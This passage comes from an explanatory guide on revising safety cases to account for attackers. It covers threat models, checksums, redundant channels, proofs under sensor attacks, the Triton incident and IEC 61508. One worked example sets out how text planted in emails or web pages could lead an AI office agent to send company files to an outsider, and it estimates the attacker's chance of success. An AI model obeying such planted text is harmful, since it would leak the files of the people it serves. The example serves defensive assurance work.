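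Attacker capabilities are easier to test. A company can hire ten skilled people for a month and give them remote access, and after a break-in investigators can compare the intruder's capabilities with those the statement assumed. But descriptions of capabilities go out of date. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects AI models to make attackers with few resources increasingly powerful. The attacker classes in RAND's 2024 report, of which Nevo was lead author, include a number of people. One person with a good AI agent may now be able to do what took several people then, so the statement should list the attackers' AI tools as well as their number.

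RAND gives each class a title, such as "Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats", but treats the title as an example and lets the definition override it. A safety case should do the same. The capabilities should determine what the claim covers, while the actor's name should explain the aim and help readers notice which actors are missing.

### Statements that fail

Suppose a safety case claims that the office agent refuses to forge receipts, but the case doesn't describe the employee who asks. The maker tested 200 plainly worded requests, while the buyer imagines an employee who spends an evening rewording one. If an employee succeeds on the fortieth rewording, the buyer will think the claim was false, the maker will think it never covered such attempts, and they won't be able to settle the disagreement from the document.

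A threat-model statement doesn't help if no event could contradict it. For example, no break-in could contradict "The agent resists sophisticated attackers, in line with industry best practice", because the developer can always reply that the attacker was more sophisticated than the ones it meant. Companies tend to call even simple intrusions sophisticated, so the word excludes few attacks. A reviewer can ask the writer to describe an attack that would disprove the claim, and should send the statement back if there isn't one.

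An exclusion can do more damage than vagueness because it looks careful. A carmaker might exclude attackers with physical access, even though owners and workshops have that access every day. Seven of the ten published attacks on car components that Breier and Hou examined used a debug, programming, boot, diagnostic or update mechanism, the kind of access that engineers and mechanics need. Exclusions aren't wrong in themselves, and RAND's SL2 is acceptable partly because RAND warns the reader about insiders. Before excluding anyone, the writer should identify the most likely attacker and check that the statement still covers that person.

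### Repairing a statement

The office agent's safety case might begin, "Threat model: malicious hackers. Trusted parties and nation-state attacks are out of scope." All the figures in the corrected version are invented.

1. Attach it to a claim. The reviewer starts with the claim that planted text cannot make the agent send company files to an outsider.
2. Replace "malicious hackers" with an actor and an aim. The attacker becomes an outsider who wants company files to sell to a rival.
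3. Find out who the "trusted parties" are. The writer meant employees and suppliers. Employees can stay out, because another claim covers them. Suppliers can't, because the agent reads their invoices and a thief who broke into a supplier's mailbox could write to it from a familiar address.
4. Add access and knowledge. The outsider can email any employee and publish web pages but can't log in to the company's systems. The agent is on sale, so the outsider can buy a copy and practise on it.
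5. Put numbers on the resources: two skilled people, one month, £10,000 and any AI model on the market. The exclusion of nation states is now unnecessary. The claim covers a state that spends no more than this, and it doesn't cover anybody who spends more.
6. Count the attempts. The company's filters let through at most 5,000 of the outsider's emails and pages in a month. In the maker's tests, one planted text in 10,000 had worked, which gives the outsider a 39% chance of at least one success. The word "cannot" was never justified. The maker strengthens the agent until the rate is about one in 100,000, which brings the chance down to 5%, and rewrites the claim to match.
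7. Say when it lapses. The writer picks a date about six months away and adds the events that would bring it forward.

The repaired entry looks like this:

- Claim: the outsider described here has at most a one-in-twenty chance of making the agent send out a company file by planting text.
  - Context: the outsider wants files to sell. The outsider can email employees, including from a supplier's mailbox, and publish web pages, but can't log in.
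  - Context: two skilled people, one month, £10,000, any AI model on the market, and a copy of the agent to practise on.
  - Context: up to 5,000 planted emails and pages reach the company's agent.
  - Excluded: employees and anyone they help, whom a separate claim covers; attackers with more people, time or money, a risk that the customer's head of security has accepted.
  - Assumption: the filters hold the outsider to 5,000 emails and pages. The security team checks this every week.
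  - Lapses: on 30 June 2027, or earlier if the agent gains a new tool or source of data, or if somebody publishes an attack that works on its model.

The weekly check is needed because the claim depends on the filters as much as on the agent. If the filters failed and let through 50,000 planted texts, the improved agent would again have a 39% chance of losing a file.

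## Checking whether accident evidence holds against an attacker

Once a security claim has a threat model, the easiest place to look for evidence is the existing safety case. Its test records and failure rates took a lot of work to produce, and some of them also hold against an attacker. To find out which, a reviewer can look for the benign assumption behind each figure, usually that chance decides something, such as which bits of a message change or which input arrives next. If the attacker in the threat model can decide it instead, the reviewer has to recalculate the figure.

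### Checksums

A checksum is a short number that a sender calculates from a message and attaches to it. The receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the results differ. *Selection of Cyclic Redundancy Code and Checksum Algorithms* (Koopman, Driscoll and Hall, 2015), a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes a hypothetical cockpit control panel that sends the autopilot messages specifying how far to raise or lower the altitude it is holding. An undetected error in a message could lead to a mid-air collision, so the chance of such an error must be no more than one in a billion per flight hour.

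When noise scrambles a message so badly that the result is essentially random, a checksum of k bits still matches by chance with probability 1/2ᵏ, or about 1 in 4.3 billion for 32 bits. Suppose the panel sends 36,000 messages an hour and noise scrambles one in a million of them. The autopilot then accepts a scrambled message about 8 times in a trillion flight hours, less than a hundredth of the rate the requirement allows.

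The better checksums also catch every error below a certain size. Koopman and colleagues report that the 32-bit cyclic redundancy code used in Ethernet detects any error of up to five bits in a message of up to 268 bits. Their analysis assumes that bit errors are random and independent. They warn that the results may not apply if faulty hardware produces errors in a pattern, so this assumption can fail even without an attacker.

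An attacker who can replace the message can calculate the right checksum for the new one and send both. The calculation is public and needs no secret, so the receiver accepts the forgery every time. A 64-bit checksum would be no better, because the attacker can recalculate that too.

Lin and colleagues contrast the checksum with a message authentication code, which the sender calculates from the message and a secret key shared only with the receiver. An attacker without the key has to guess the code. If the code is well designed and 32 bits long, each guess has about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of success. This is the same figure as for the checksum, but it now applies to forgeries. However, an attacker who can make 1,000 guesses a second will get through all the possible codes in about 50 days. With a 64-bit code, the same search would take over 500 million years. The required code length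 therefore depends partly on the number of attempts in the threat model.

The keyed code prevents forgery only while the key is secret. If every panel of the same model uses the same key, an attacker may only need to buy one panel and extract the key from it. The code also doesn't stop an attacker from recording a genuine message and sending it again. In the altitude example, a repeated instruction to climb 1,000 feet would take the aircraft up another 1,000 feet. The sender can prevent this by including a serial number or time in each message and calculating the code from that as well.

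The European railway standard *EN 50159:2026* requires engineers to consider unauthorised access when they classify a communication link. Category 1 links are closed, with known participants and a negligible risk of unauthorised access. Categories 2 and 3 are open, and in Category 3 the risk of unauthorised access is not negligible, so separate cybersecurity standards apply. A safety case that puts a link in Category 1 therefore assumes that the risk of an attacker gaining access is negligible, and reviewers can check this assumption. It may stop being true if a maintenance team connects the link to another network.

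A mechanism's name can suggest more protection against an attacker than it provides. For example, a draft of the standard, *prEN 50159:2025* (2025), defines a "manipulation detection code" that uses no secret key. An attacker can recalculate this code as easily as a checksum, unless the calculation includes data that the attacker doesn't know.

Encryption isn't a substitute for a keyed code either, because it does not protect a message against corruption, as *prEN 50159:2025* notes. It can even weaken the accident evidence. If the sender encrypts the checksum along with the message, one wrong bit on the line can become many wrong bits after decryption. Koopman and colleagues advise engineers to presume that the checksum's guarantee about small errors is then lost. An engineer who adds encryption to support a security claim therefore has to recheck the accident claim.

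### Redundant channels

The simple calculation for the mixer's switches assumed that failures are independent. On that assumption, two protective channels that each fail once in 10,000 demands will fail together once in 100 million. But if one failure in a hundred has a cause that also disables the other channel, they will fail together about once in a million demands.

If one exploit defeats both channels, an attacker who has it can make them fail together on every demand. The saboteur at the bakery had to disable two switches, but an attacker who exploits software that both channels run needs to find only one flaw. Assuming independent failures, adding a third identical channel would reduce the estimated chance of accidental failure to one in a trillion, but it would make almost no difference to this attacker.

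Channels with different designs do help, although the benefit is hard to express as a failure rate. Suppose an attacker needs a month to find a way into each of two unlike channels. Getting into both then takes two months, so a claim about an attacker who has only one month may hold. The second channel adds a month of work, but multiplying two small failure probabilities doesn't measure that benefit.

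Supporting such a claim requires a list of what the channels share. Two controllers from different manufacturers may get their updates from the same server or accept the same maintenance password. An attacker who controls that server or knows that password may not need a flaw in either controller. Reliability records are a poor guide to such connections, because a shared password doesn't wear out as a physical component does.

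Even without an attacker, engineers can overestimate what a second safeguard adds. They often put two checksums on the same message, but Koopman and colleagues found no evidence that the second raises the number of wrong bits that the receiver is sure to catch. Although it does tend to catch more of the larger errors, they warn that any estimate of the gain has to allow for errors that both checksums miss. Engineers therefore can't assume that two 32-bit checksums miss only one error in 2⁶⁴. An attacker forging a message would recalculate both checksums to match it.

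### Failure-free tests

Suppose a company runs 3,000 random tests of a product and none fails. If p is the true chance of failure per use, the chance of 3,000 successes is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%, so the company can state with 95% confidence that the product fails in at most 0.1% of uses. The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and that customers will use the product the way the testers did.

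An attacker can use it far more often than a customer does. If the failure rate really is 0.1%, the chance of at least one failure in 10,000 tries is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.995%.

The 0.1% figure is only an upper limit, so the true rate may be well below it, but the tests don't show that it is. To limit the attacker to a 5% chance of success in 10,000 tries, the company would need a failure rate of about 1 in 195,000. Showing this with the same confidence would take about 584,000 tests without a failure.

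Even those tests would cover only an attacker who picks inputs at random, and random testing may never reach the inputs that a real attacker looks for.

Koopman and colleagues tested a 32-bit checksum for aviation networks. For messages of 4,064 bits, they ran about a trillion random trials with exactly three wrong bits in each, and the checksum missed 1,064 of the errors. For messages of 4,032 bits, a similar number of trials produced no misses. They thought it very likely that the checksum catches every three-bit error at the shorter length, but they did not treat the trials as proof, because an undetectable pattern could still exist. If noise is the only danger, a pattern that turns up less than once in a trillion errors hardly matters, but an attacker who can work out one such pattern could use it to corrupt a message without being detected by the checksum.

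For cyclic redundancy codes, engineers could check every possible error of a given size, whatever the message. This evidence holds against an attacker who can change no more than that many bits, because no untested error is left to choose. But an attacker who can change three bits can usually change the whole message. An exhaustive check removes the need to assume that errors occur by chance, but the evidence still covers only the errors the engineers checked.

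### Proofs and the world they assume

A mathematical proof can cover infinitely many cases. But proofs about cyber-physical systems, in which software senses and controls physical equipment, depend on assumptions about that equipment.

Take a car that is travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle and can brake at 8 m/s². If the brakes act at once, its stopping distance is

v²/2a = 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 m.

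The distance sensor may be wrong by up to 1 m, so the controller brakes as soon as the reading falls to 26 m. The obstacle is then at least 25 m away, and the car stops in time. This argument holds for any error of up to 1 m, including a deliberate one, so an attacker who can shift the reading by only half a metre can't cause a crash.

Now suppose an attack on the car's perception makes the obstacle seem 10 m further away than it is. When the reading falls to 26 m, the real distance is 16 m. The controller brakes as designed, but the car hits the obstacle at 12 m/s (43 km/h). The proof is still valid, but it showed only that the car stops if the sensor error is at most 1 m, so rechecking it would not reveal the problem.

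Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, express the relationship between a proof and the real system as a formula:

(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (u ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G)

The symbol ⊨ means "satisfies". The proof establishes the first bracket, that the model m, together with design materials x such as training data, satisfies the guarantee Ĝ. The second bracket requires the assumption A to hold for u, which combines the model and its materials with the real system and its surroundings. If both brackets are true, the real system w in its environment e satisfies the corresponding real-world guarantee G. For the car, Ĝ is that the modelled car always stops, A is that the sensor error is at most 1 m and the brakes deliver 8 m/s², and G is that the real car stops. If A is false, the car may still stop, but the proof no longer gives any reason to think it will.

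Li and colleagues studied which assumptions researchers make in 104 papers on the control, verification and runtime monitoring of cyber-physical systems, published between 2014 and 2024. They extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees, then labelled each guarantee by the property it concerned. Some guarantees received more than one label. Of the 496 labels, 27% were for safety and 1% were for security.

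The survey shows that readers shouldn't expect a typical proof from these three fields to cover attackers. But the 1% figure can't show that researchers neglect the security of cyber-physical systems, because Li and colleagues deliberately left that topic out of their search. The same exclusion weakens their conclusion that most work on these systems concentrates on normal conditions rather than adversarial ones.

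The findings about sensors are more useful to a reviewer. Assumptions about sensing and perception received only 8.5% of the assumption labels, while those about the mathematical model received 53.8%. Li and colleagues suspect that many papers assume accurate sensing without saying so. In the braking example, such a paper would leave out the 1 m, and a reader would have no figure to compare with what an attacker can do. Some of the gap may exist because the survey's broad label for modelling absorbed some sensing assumptions and because authors short of pages left others out.

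Li and colleagues, for example, cite a proof by Yang and Ozay that explicitly assumes a limit on how many measurements can go missing in any stretch of a given length. If the limit is two in every ten, the proof holds whether a loose cable or an attacker causes the losses, but it no longer holds if the attacker can block three. A reviewer can therefore ask an engineer what it would take to block three, which is much easier to answer than whether the system is "secure".

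Li and colleagues recommend that researchers state such limits and show how their results change when sensing gets worse. For a security claim, the writer also has to show that the attacker in the threat model can't exceed those limits.

### Alarms that are meant to keep the assumption true

An engineer might hope to enforce the limit with an alarm. The controller predicts each sensor reading and raises the alarm if the reading it receives differs from the prediction by more than a threshold. An attacker who wants to stay hidden then has to keep each false reading within that threshold.

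Stafström, Arnström and colleagues (2026), in *Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks*, worked out when this is enough. Their attacker controls every sensor but stays below the threshold. They study linear systems, in which doubling a disturbance doubles its effect, and compare two limits on the error in the controller's estimate of what the system is doing. The limit for normal operation also covers the attack if

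D + H ≤ N,

where N is the normal limit, D is the most error that ordinary disturbances can cause once genuine readings no longer correct the estimate, and H is the most that the attacker can add without setting off the alarm. An engineer can check this before the system goes into service, without guessing the attacker's strategy.

However, the condition rarely holds if the engineer sets the threshold high enough to rule out false alarms. The limit under attack is then at least as large as the normal one, and usually larger. Stafström and colleagues conclude that a guarantee of this kind probably requires the operator to accept some false alarms. In their numerical example, a sensor attack disabled a safety filter (a program that overrides dangerous commands) because the filter relied on the smaller, normal limit.

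The braking car can't meet the condition at any threshold. The condition requires errors in the estimate to die away on their own when no genuine readings arrive, and nothing in the car's motion corrects a wrong distance. A falsification that grows by a few centimetres with each reading could reach 10 m without triggering an alarm.

The engineer could instead design for the larger error. A controller that allows for a 10 m error has to brake at 35 m, so when the sensor isn't under attack, the car will stop about 10 m short of every obstacle. Drivers might not tolerate this for long. Stafström and colleagues acknowledge that a larger allowance can make a system perform worse, and they propose changing how heavily the controller relies on its sensors as another way to limit the damage.

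The results also depend on the attacker wanting to avoid detection, and someone who wants to cause a single crash may not care about that. If the driver takes a second and a half to react to the alarm, the car has already travelled 30 m.

### Proofs that include an attacker

Other researchers include the attacker in the proof from the start. *Secondary Safety Control for Systems with Sector Bounded Nonlinearities* (Lin, Chong and Murguia, 2025) begins with a controller designed without considering attacks. It adds a second controller that uses only protected sensors and actuators (the parts that move or adjust the equipment), such as ones wired directly to the plant. The method designs the second controller so that it provably keeps the plant within safe limits while an attacker falsifies the other signals, and the controller doesn't need to detect the attack to do this.

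For the car, the equivalent would be a second distance sensor with its own connection to the brakes. The proof holds only if the false signals are limited in size and the attacker can't reach the protected parts. The mathematics doesn't establish either condition. A proof for a remote attacker doesn't cover a mechanic who can plug a laptop into the second sensor. The method still helps the security team, because protecting one sensor is less work than protecting all of them.

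Badr and Al Maruf (2025), in *A Scalable Design Approach to Resilient Architectures for Interconnected Cyber-Physical Systems*, accept that attackers will sometimes get in and ask how quickly each part of a system has to recover. An attacker may take over several parts in any order, at the same time or one after another, and give them any command that their equipment can carry out. The system stays safe throughout if

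c + ρ₁t₁ + ρ₂t₂ + … ≥ 0.

Here c is the margin between the system's normal operating range and the edge of safety. Each ρ is a negative number giving the fastest rate at which bad commands to one part can use up the margin, and each t is the time that part takes to recover. The order of the attacks doesn't matter because the formula adds up the largest loss of margin that attacks on each part can cause.

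Badr and Al Maruf tested the method on the temperature of connected rooms. Suppose, using invented figures, that a building starts 6 degrees from its limit and an attacker can use up 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 degrees of that margin a minute through the controls of three rooms. If every room recovers in 10 minutes, the losses come to 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 degrees and the building just stays safe. If the third room takes 15 minutes, the losses could reach 7.5 degrees and safety is no longer guaranteed. The owner should therefore buy the fastest recovery system for the third room. The formula is cautious, so a building that fails it might still survive an attack.

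The guarantee assumes that the attacker takes over each part at most once in a cycle of attacks, and that the system then has time to regain its full margin before the next cycle begins. A security reviewer should challenge this assumption first. Restarting a controller can remove an intruder without repairing the flaw that let them in, and an attacker who still knows about the flaw has no reason to wait before using it again. The recovery time also needs testing against someone trying to prevent recovery, since a restart that takes two minutes after a power cut might take much longer after an attack.

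In both cases the researchers have replaced the benign assumption with statements about what an attacker can do. This is progress, because a security team can test whether a sensor is out of the attacker's reach or a controller recovers on time. But "proved safe under attack" means little until the reader compares those statements with the threat model.

### When the safety response gives the attacker a way in

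Safety cases also rely on recovery after a fault, in which an alarm sounds, operators follow a written procedure, and the plant returns to normal. The evidence might be a record of drills in which the procedure worked every time. The benign assumption is that following the procedure doesn't help an attacker.

Podder, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Graph*, found a case in which accident evidence does hold against an attacker. They built a test version of a chemical plant, with a simulated process and working control software on a small network, and described it in a form that a planning program could search. The description combined the steps an attacker could take, how one fault leads to another, and the procedures that follow each fault. It covered 32 faults and about 190 procedural steps, which they took from safety manuals.

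They first left out the safety procedures and asked whether an attacker with a foothold in the office network could make the reactor rupture. The program found that the attacker could cause a pressure fault but not a rupture. When they added the procedures, it found a complete path to a rupture. One step required the operators to inspect the control software from an engineering computer that normally stays disconnected. Connecting it for the inspection let the attacker reach it and use it to change the plant's settings. The response could still seem to the operators to be going normally.

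Podder and colleagues then carried out the path on the test plant to confirm that each step worked. The path no longer worked when they changed the description to keep the engineering computer isolated during the inspection. It also failed if the operators skipped the inspection, but that would be a poor remedy because the inspection is meant to find real faults. A railway code of practice from NPSA, Britain's protective security authority, gives guidance on resolving such conflicts between safety and security.

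A single simulated plant can't show how common the problem is in real ones. But the first search shows how a reviewer could be misled, because "no path to a rupture" was correct for a description that left out the safety procedures. The second description includes only known software flaws and assumes that the attacker can't change the written procedures, although the attacker can falsify what the operators see. Even if the program finds no path after the repair, an attacker with an unknown flaw may still be able to cause a rupture.

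A reviewer can look for the same problem without a planning program by reading each emergency procedure and noting what it connects, unlocks or switches off. For each change, the safety case should record whether the attacker in the threat model could trigger the procedure, and what that attacker could reach during it. At the chemical plant, the attacker could trigger the procedure by causing the pressure fault that led the operators to connect the computer.

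## Revising an existing safety case to include attackers

Once a reviewer has found the figures that don't hold against an attacker, the safety case around them usually has to change too. In 2013, Bloomfield and colleagues worked through an example for a small device, such as a smart sensor or an infusion pump (which feeds a drug into a patient's vein at a rate that a nurse sets). They first outlined a safety case without attackers. Then, to account for attackers, they decided for each claim whether to change it, extend its argument or treat its evidence differently.

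### The device, claim by claim

The top claim is that the device, once installed, delivers its service "OK", which includes being safe. Safety cases often leave the device's surroundings implicit. For the pump, that would mean assuming a ward where everyone wants the patient to recover. Bloomfield and colleagues add a threat model, which must also list any outside protection the claim relies on, such as the hospital's firewall. They also add a second claim, that the device doesn't help anyone attack it or other systems. The original top claim would still be true if a pump gave every patient the right dose while an intruder used it to reach the hospital's records.

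In a 2017 paper on smart devices in nuclear plants, Bloomfield and colleagues graded attackers from A to E. Level A is someone with no access to the system, perhaps running somebody else's attack program. Level E is an expert who can build large test rigs, use proprietary information and influence expert insiders. Level B includes people who unwittingly connect an infected machine, whom a writer would miss by listing only people with bad motives.

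The outline then splits into two claims, that the device is OK now and that it will stay OK. The argument for the second claim covers "all (benign) events", such as a broken component. Few safety cases state their benign assumption so openly. The wording is easy to correct, since the argument now has to cover malicious events and include a claim that somebody will detect them and respond. Evidence is harder to find, because engineers can measure how fast a pump's motor wears out, but its encryption may be sound for ten years and then fail in the week that somebody publishes an attack. The hospital may therefore have to replace pumps that still work. The 2017 paper adds that security shouldn't depend on anything hard to change, which conflicts with safety engineers' preference for leaving a tested design alone.

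The claims about configuration and training keep their wording but need more support. A second person might check the pump's settings, for example, and the hospital might restrict who can use the configuration tool.

An evaluator usually tests a sample pump rather than the one a hospital will use, so the safety case claims that the supply chain delivers an equivalent device. Bloomfield and colleagues consider this claim tricky to support even without an attacker, because of "small" changes to digital systems. With an attacker, delivery notes and serial numbers are no longer enough, since they don't show whether anyone altered the software on the way. The Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* (2022) describes an alleged example from industry. American prosecutors allege that between 2012 and 2014 Russian intelligence officers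 broke into the suppliers of industrial control systems and hid malware in genuine software updates, and that through this and other methods they put malware on more than 17,000 devices. Checking that an update came from the usual supplier would probably not have protected those suppliers' customers.

Attackers can also target the evidence. Safety standards already require engineers to justify their trust in software tools, such as the compiler that turns source code into a working program, but that justification normally concerns mistakes. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that a tool might also be made to insert malicious code or leave findings out of its reports. A sabotaged analysis tool can produce the same clean report as a sound one. The researchers suggest mapping each claim and item of evidence to the organisation responsible for it, which would show a reviewer how much of the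 case depends on one supplier's honesty. It would then be worth buying a second tool from another supplier where that dependence is greatest.

Finally, the revised case needs two claims about confidentiality. The first is that the device doesn't leak information that would make an attack much more likely to succeed. The second is that it protects information that is valuable in itself, such as a control algorithm. The original case didn't need the first claim, because accidental faults such as a worn motor don't become more likely when outsiders learn how the device works. The safety case itself may also need protection. Johnson and Kelly warn that a transparent safety argument shows an attacker the system's weaknesses, so the hospital might give the regulator the full document and publish a shorter one.

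The example is only an outline, and Bloomfield and colleagues expect it to be "problematical" to show that security risks are as low as reasonably practicable. Nobody has a good estimate of how often someone will attack, so engineers can't tell how much risk an improvement would remove.

### The same hazards with different likelihoods

Bloomfield and colleagues hold that an attacker changes the likelihoods but not the hazards, which saves engineers some work. For example, engineers can reuse their analysis of what happens when an infusion pump delivers a wrong dose, whether a nurse mistyped the rate or an intruder changed it, but they have to re-estimate the likelihood of an accident.

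*Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* describes three ways in which an intruder can upset that estimate. The intruder can cause a hazard, make it more frequent, or disable the function that protects against it. Its example is a chemical reactor that experience suggests will overheat at most once a year. Suppose that a protective function then has to shut off the supply of chemicals, and that it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing each time. The expected number of accidents is

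accidents per year = demands per year × chance of failure per demand.

If a reactor's protective function fails on one in 1,000 demands, one demand a year leads to an average of one accident every 1,000 years. An intruder who makes the reactor overheat every day raises that to about one accident every three years, without touching the protective function. This assumes that each demand carries the same independent chance of failure, though daily overheating might also wear out the equipment. If the intruder disables the protective function beforehand, the first overheating can cause an accident.

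The list of hazards stays the same only if it was already complete. Engineers routinely leave out combinations of events that they consider too unlikely to matter. StJohn-Green and Wetherill (2019), in *If it is not (cyber) secure, it is not safe*, give the example of pumps that set up oscillations in a plant while its sensors also misreport. An attacker might deliberately cause that combination, even though it would hardly ever occur by chance. They advise engineers to revisit the conditions they once judged not credible. The confidentiality claims in the 2013 example also add dangers that the original analysis had no reason to list. The rule therefore works best for physical hazards, using a list that still includes those judged not credible.

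StJohn-Green and Wetherill also warn against treating an attack tree, a diagram of the ways an attacker could reach a goal, as equivalent to a safety engineer's fault tree. Nobody can show that an attack tree is complete, because it contains only the attacks its creators thought of. The revised estimate should therefore list the attacks the engineers examined.

### The Triton attack

In 2017, attackers installed malware on the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. Safety controllers shut a plant down when conditions become dangerous, and are separate from the controllers that run the process. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) attributes the attack to a Russian research institute. Hart Energy reports that earlier accounts identified the plant as Petro Rabigh, in Saudi Arabia.

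The Department of Justice has charged an employee of the institute. It says the attackers designed the malware to disable the safety system while making it appear to work normally, which would have let them damage the plant and injure people nearby. Instead the malware caused a fault, and the safety system shut the plant down twice. These are allegations in an indictment, but investigators don't seem to dispute that the controllers were the target.

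The controllers came from Schneider Electric's Triconex range. Buyers of such equipment relied on certificates like the one that TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, issued for version 10.2.1 of the Tricon controller, although the plant may have had a different version. It approves the controller for uses including emergency shutdown in systems that are safe when the power is off. TÜV Rheinland tested the controller against standards for functional safety, electromagnetic interference, furnaces, boilers and fire alarms, none of which is a security standard.

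Schneider Electric advertises the Tricon for uses up to Safety Integrity Level 3 (SIL 3). For a function that rarely has to act, SIL 3 corresponds to a failure rate between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 demands. The company also reports more than a billion hours of operation with no failure on demand. Both are accident claims, and the second could still be true after the Triton attack, because the plant did shut down.

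A safety case that relied on the controllers would have lost several other claims:

- The controller runs only the program that the engineers tested. The malware made this false.
- A controller that appears healthy will act when it has to. The attackers designed the malware to separate the appearance from the ability.
- The safety system fails independently of whatever endangers the plant. Attackers who had disabled the shutdown could then have tried to create the emergency themselves.
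- Three processors are safer than one. The Tricon triplicates its processors so that a single faulty one can't prevent a shutdown, but that argument doesn't cover malicious software that reaches all three.

The last claim held up better than the argument for it justified. StJohn-Green and Wetherill think the attackers made a mistake and that the checks between the three processors exposed them. The design for accidents therefore seems to have prevented a disaster. But a safety case couldn't have guaranteed this in advance, since attackers who didn't make that mistake might have passed the same checks. The claims about worn-out components were unaffected, as was the claim that the controller shuts the plant down when it detects a fault.

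Some of the protection against tampering has to come from the plant rather than the controller. A physical key switch on the Tricon determines whether it accepts changes to its program. When the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviewed the Tricon for use in reactors, it relied on this switch together with each plant's own procedures. NRC's *Resolution of Comments by the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation* records that the manufacturer requested a change in how the draft described those procedures, from preventing the connection of a programming computer during operation to controlling it. The revised wording is more accurate, and a security reviewer can see from it that the computer may sometimes be connected. Only the plant can provide evidence about who holds the key and when they turn it.

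Later models also have security certificates. CPECN's *Controller enables profitable safety for high-hazard industries* presents the Tricon CX 11.3 as the first system of its kind with both safety and security certificates. But ISASecure lists version 12 as certified to Security Level 1 of IEC 62443, a level that isn't meant to stop deliberate attacks.

### What IEC 61508 requires

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, requires engineers to identify hazards under all reasonably foreseeable circumstances, including "malevolent or unauthorised action". If such an action is reasonably foreseeable, they "should" analyse the security threats, and if they find any, they "should" analyse the vulnerabilities. In standards, "should" marks a recommendation, so engineers can comply without doing either analysis. The part on hardware doesn't mention security. The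 only security provision in the part on software is that the product's safety manual include details of any security measures.

IEC 61511, the related standard for process plants, is stricter. Its 2016 edition, which IEC (2026) still sells, requires a security risk assessment and a design that can withstand the risks the assessment identifies. But the duty can fall on the plant's owner rather than the supplier, so a controller's certificate doesn't show that anyone has carried out the assessment. StJohn-Green and Wetherill add that the standard doesn't define the assessment or specify when to repeat it, although a newly discovered flaw can suddenly make it obsolete.

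A third edition of IEC 61508 is nearly ready. Voting on its first part closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*. The new edition requires malevolent action to be considered only in the analysis of hazards and risks, and refers readers to other standards for the rest. BSI's 2025 draft of the same document called it "essential" to protect against foreseeable cyber risks, but excluded precautions against unauthorised people. *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published*, a mailing-list message from someone involved in maintaining the standard, had described cybersecurity as "essentially completely left out" of an earlier draft and predicted that people would be unhappy about it.

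There is a reasonable case for this division of labour, since security methods change faster than a standard that goes sixteen years between editions. As a result, though, compliance with IEC 61508 is evidence that engineers considered attackers but little evidence that the system can resist them.

Other documents state this boundary more clearly. The OPC Foundation's standard for safety messages between machines covers only functional safety and assumes that the underlying mechanisms "already provide adequate security". A safety case that cites the standard should quote that assumption and provide evidence for it. IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2023) covers intentional malicious actions but excludes physical manipulation such as rewiring, so it could help with an intruder on the bakery's network but not with a saboteur at the control cabinet.

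### One case, two linked cases or an amended case

The writer also has to decide where to put the new claims. One option is to merge safety and security into a single case and treat them as equals. Researchers at McMaster University did this in 2018 for over-the-air software updates for cars, and the work helped them find a vulnerability in an implementation of Uptane, a framework for such updates. They later began to doubt the approach, as Bandur, Lawford and colleagues explain in *Using Assurance Cases to Prevent Malicious Behaviour from Targeting Safety Vulnerabilities* (2023). Malicious acts can bypass the protections that a safety argument relies on, so the researchers thought it might be better to start from the safety argument and look for places where malicious acts would defeat it.

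A merged case is also hard to keep up to date. Johnson and Kelly observe that several major security patches can come out before a combined analysis is finished. A hospital with a merged case for its pumps might always be working on an outdated version.

In Johnson and Kelly's own proposal, separate safety and security teams exchange information at planned points and produce two linked cases. The links join individual records, so if the security team finds a flaw in the pump's wireless connection, for example, the safety team can follow the link to the hazard of a wrong dose and see which estimate to revisit. *Assuring Safety and Security* (Johnson, 2020) develops this into five steps: agreeing the goals, terms and exchange points; modelling each team's process; modelling its argument; linking the records; and updating them. Case studies, including one on an insulin pump, suggested that the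 approach had "some utility", but Johnson calls the evaluation partial. The obvious weakness is that the teams may not think to make a link they later need.

Bandur and colleagues propose instead to amend the safety case to account for malicious intent. They demonstrate this on a fast-food coffee cup, which they chose because it contains no software. The claims in the original case are that moisture, pressure and toxic substances won't harm the cups in storage, that the packaging carries storage instructions, and that somebody checks the store every week. Bandur and colleagues work down the argument one level at a time and mark each claim that malicious acts could defeat. They first add separate claims about restricting access to the store, protecting the packages from tampering and vetting the staff.

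This is simple, but they think it has serious drawbacks. The two sets of claims overlap, and a reader who studies them separately may miss how one affects the other. So they rewrite the claims together. The weekly check, for instance, originally relied on one honest person to look for damage. Now at least two people check for tampering as well as damage, and they sign a record that nobody can alter.

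The amended case is easy for safety engineers to follow because it keeps their argument. But Bandur and colleagues say it isn't a full security analysis, and they leave a systematic method for future work. One of their rewritten claims is that moisture, pressure and toxic substances "cannot harm" the cups "by accident or malicious action". This claim doesn't specify an attacker, so testing it would require a threat model.

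Amending an existing safety case is the best way to start, because it shows which claims need more support. The detailed security evidence can then go into a linked case, which the security team can update without reopening the whole safety argument. A merged case makes more sense for a new and fairly simple product with one small team.

Current practice in Britain leans towards linked cases. The Safety-Critical Systems Club, an association of safety engineers, published *Security Informed Safety* (2025) because engineers had little guidance on how to structure a joint argument. It uses Johnson and Kelly's framework to extend a code of practice from the Institution of Engineering and Technology. According to the club's *Security Informed Safety Working Group*, guidance on evaluating the risks, including trade-offs between safety and security, was still in development in 2025. Engineers therefore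 have more advice on when safety and security teams should talk than on how to resolve their disagreements.

Regulators can make the exchange harder. The NRC reviews safety when it licenses a system but checks security through later inspections, and it acknowledges that this may cause difficulties when a plant upgrades its digital controls. Changing the design may be expensive by the time the security inspectors arrive.

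### Conflicts between safety and security

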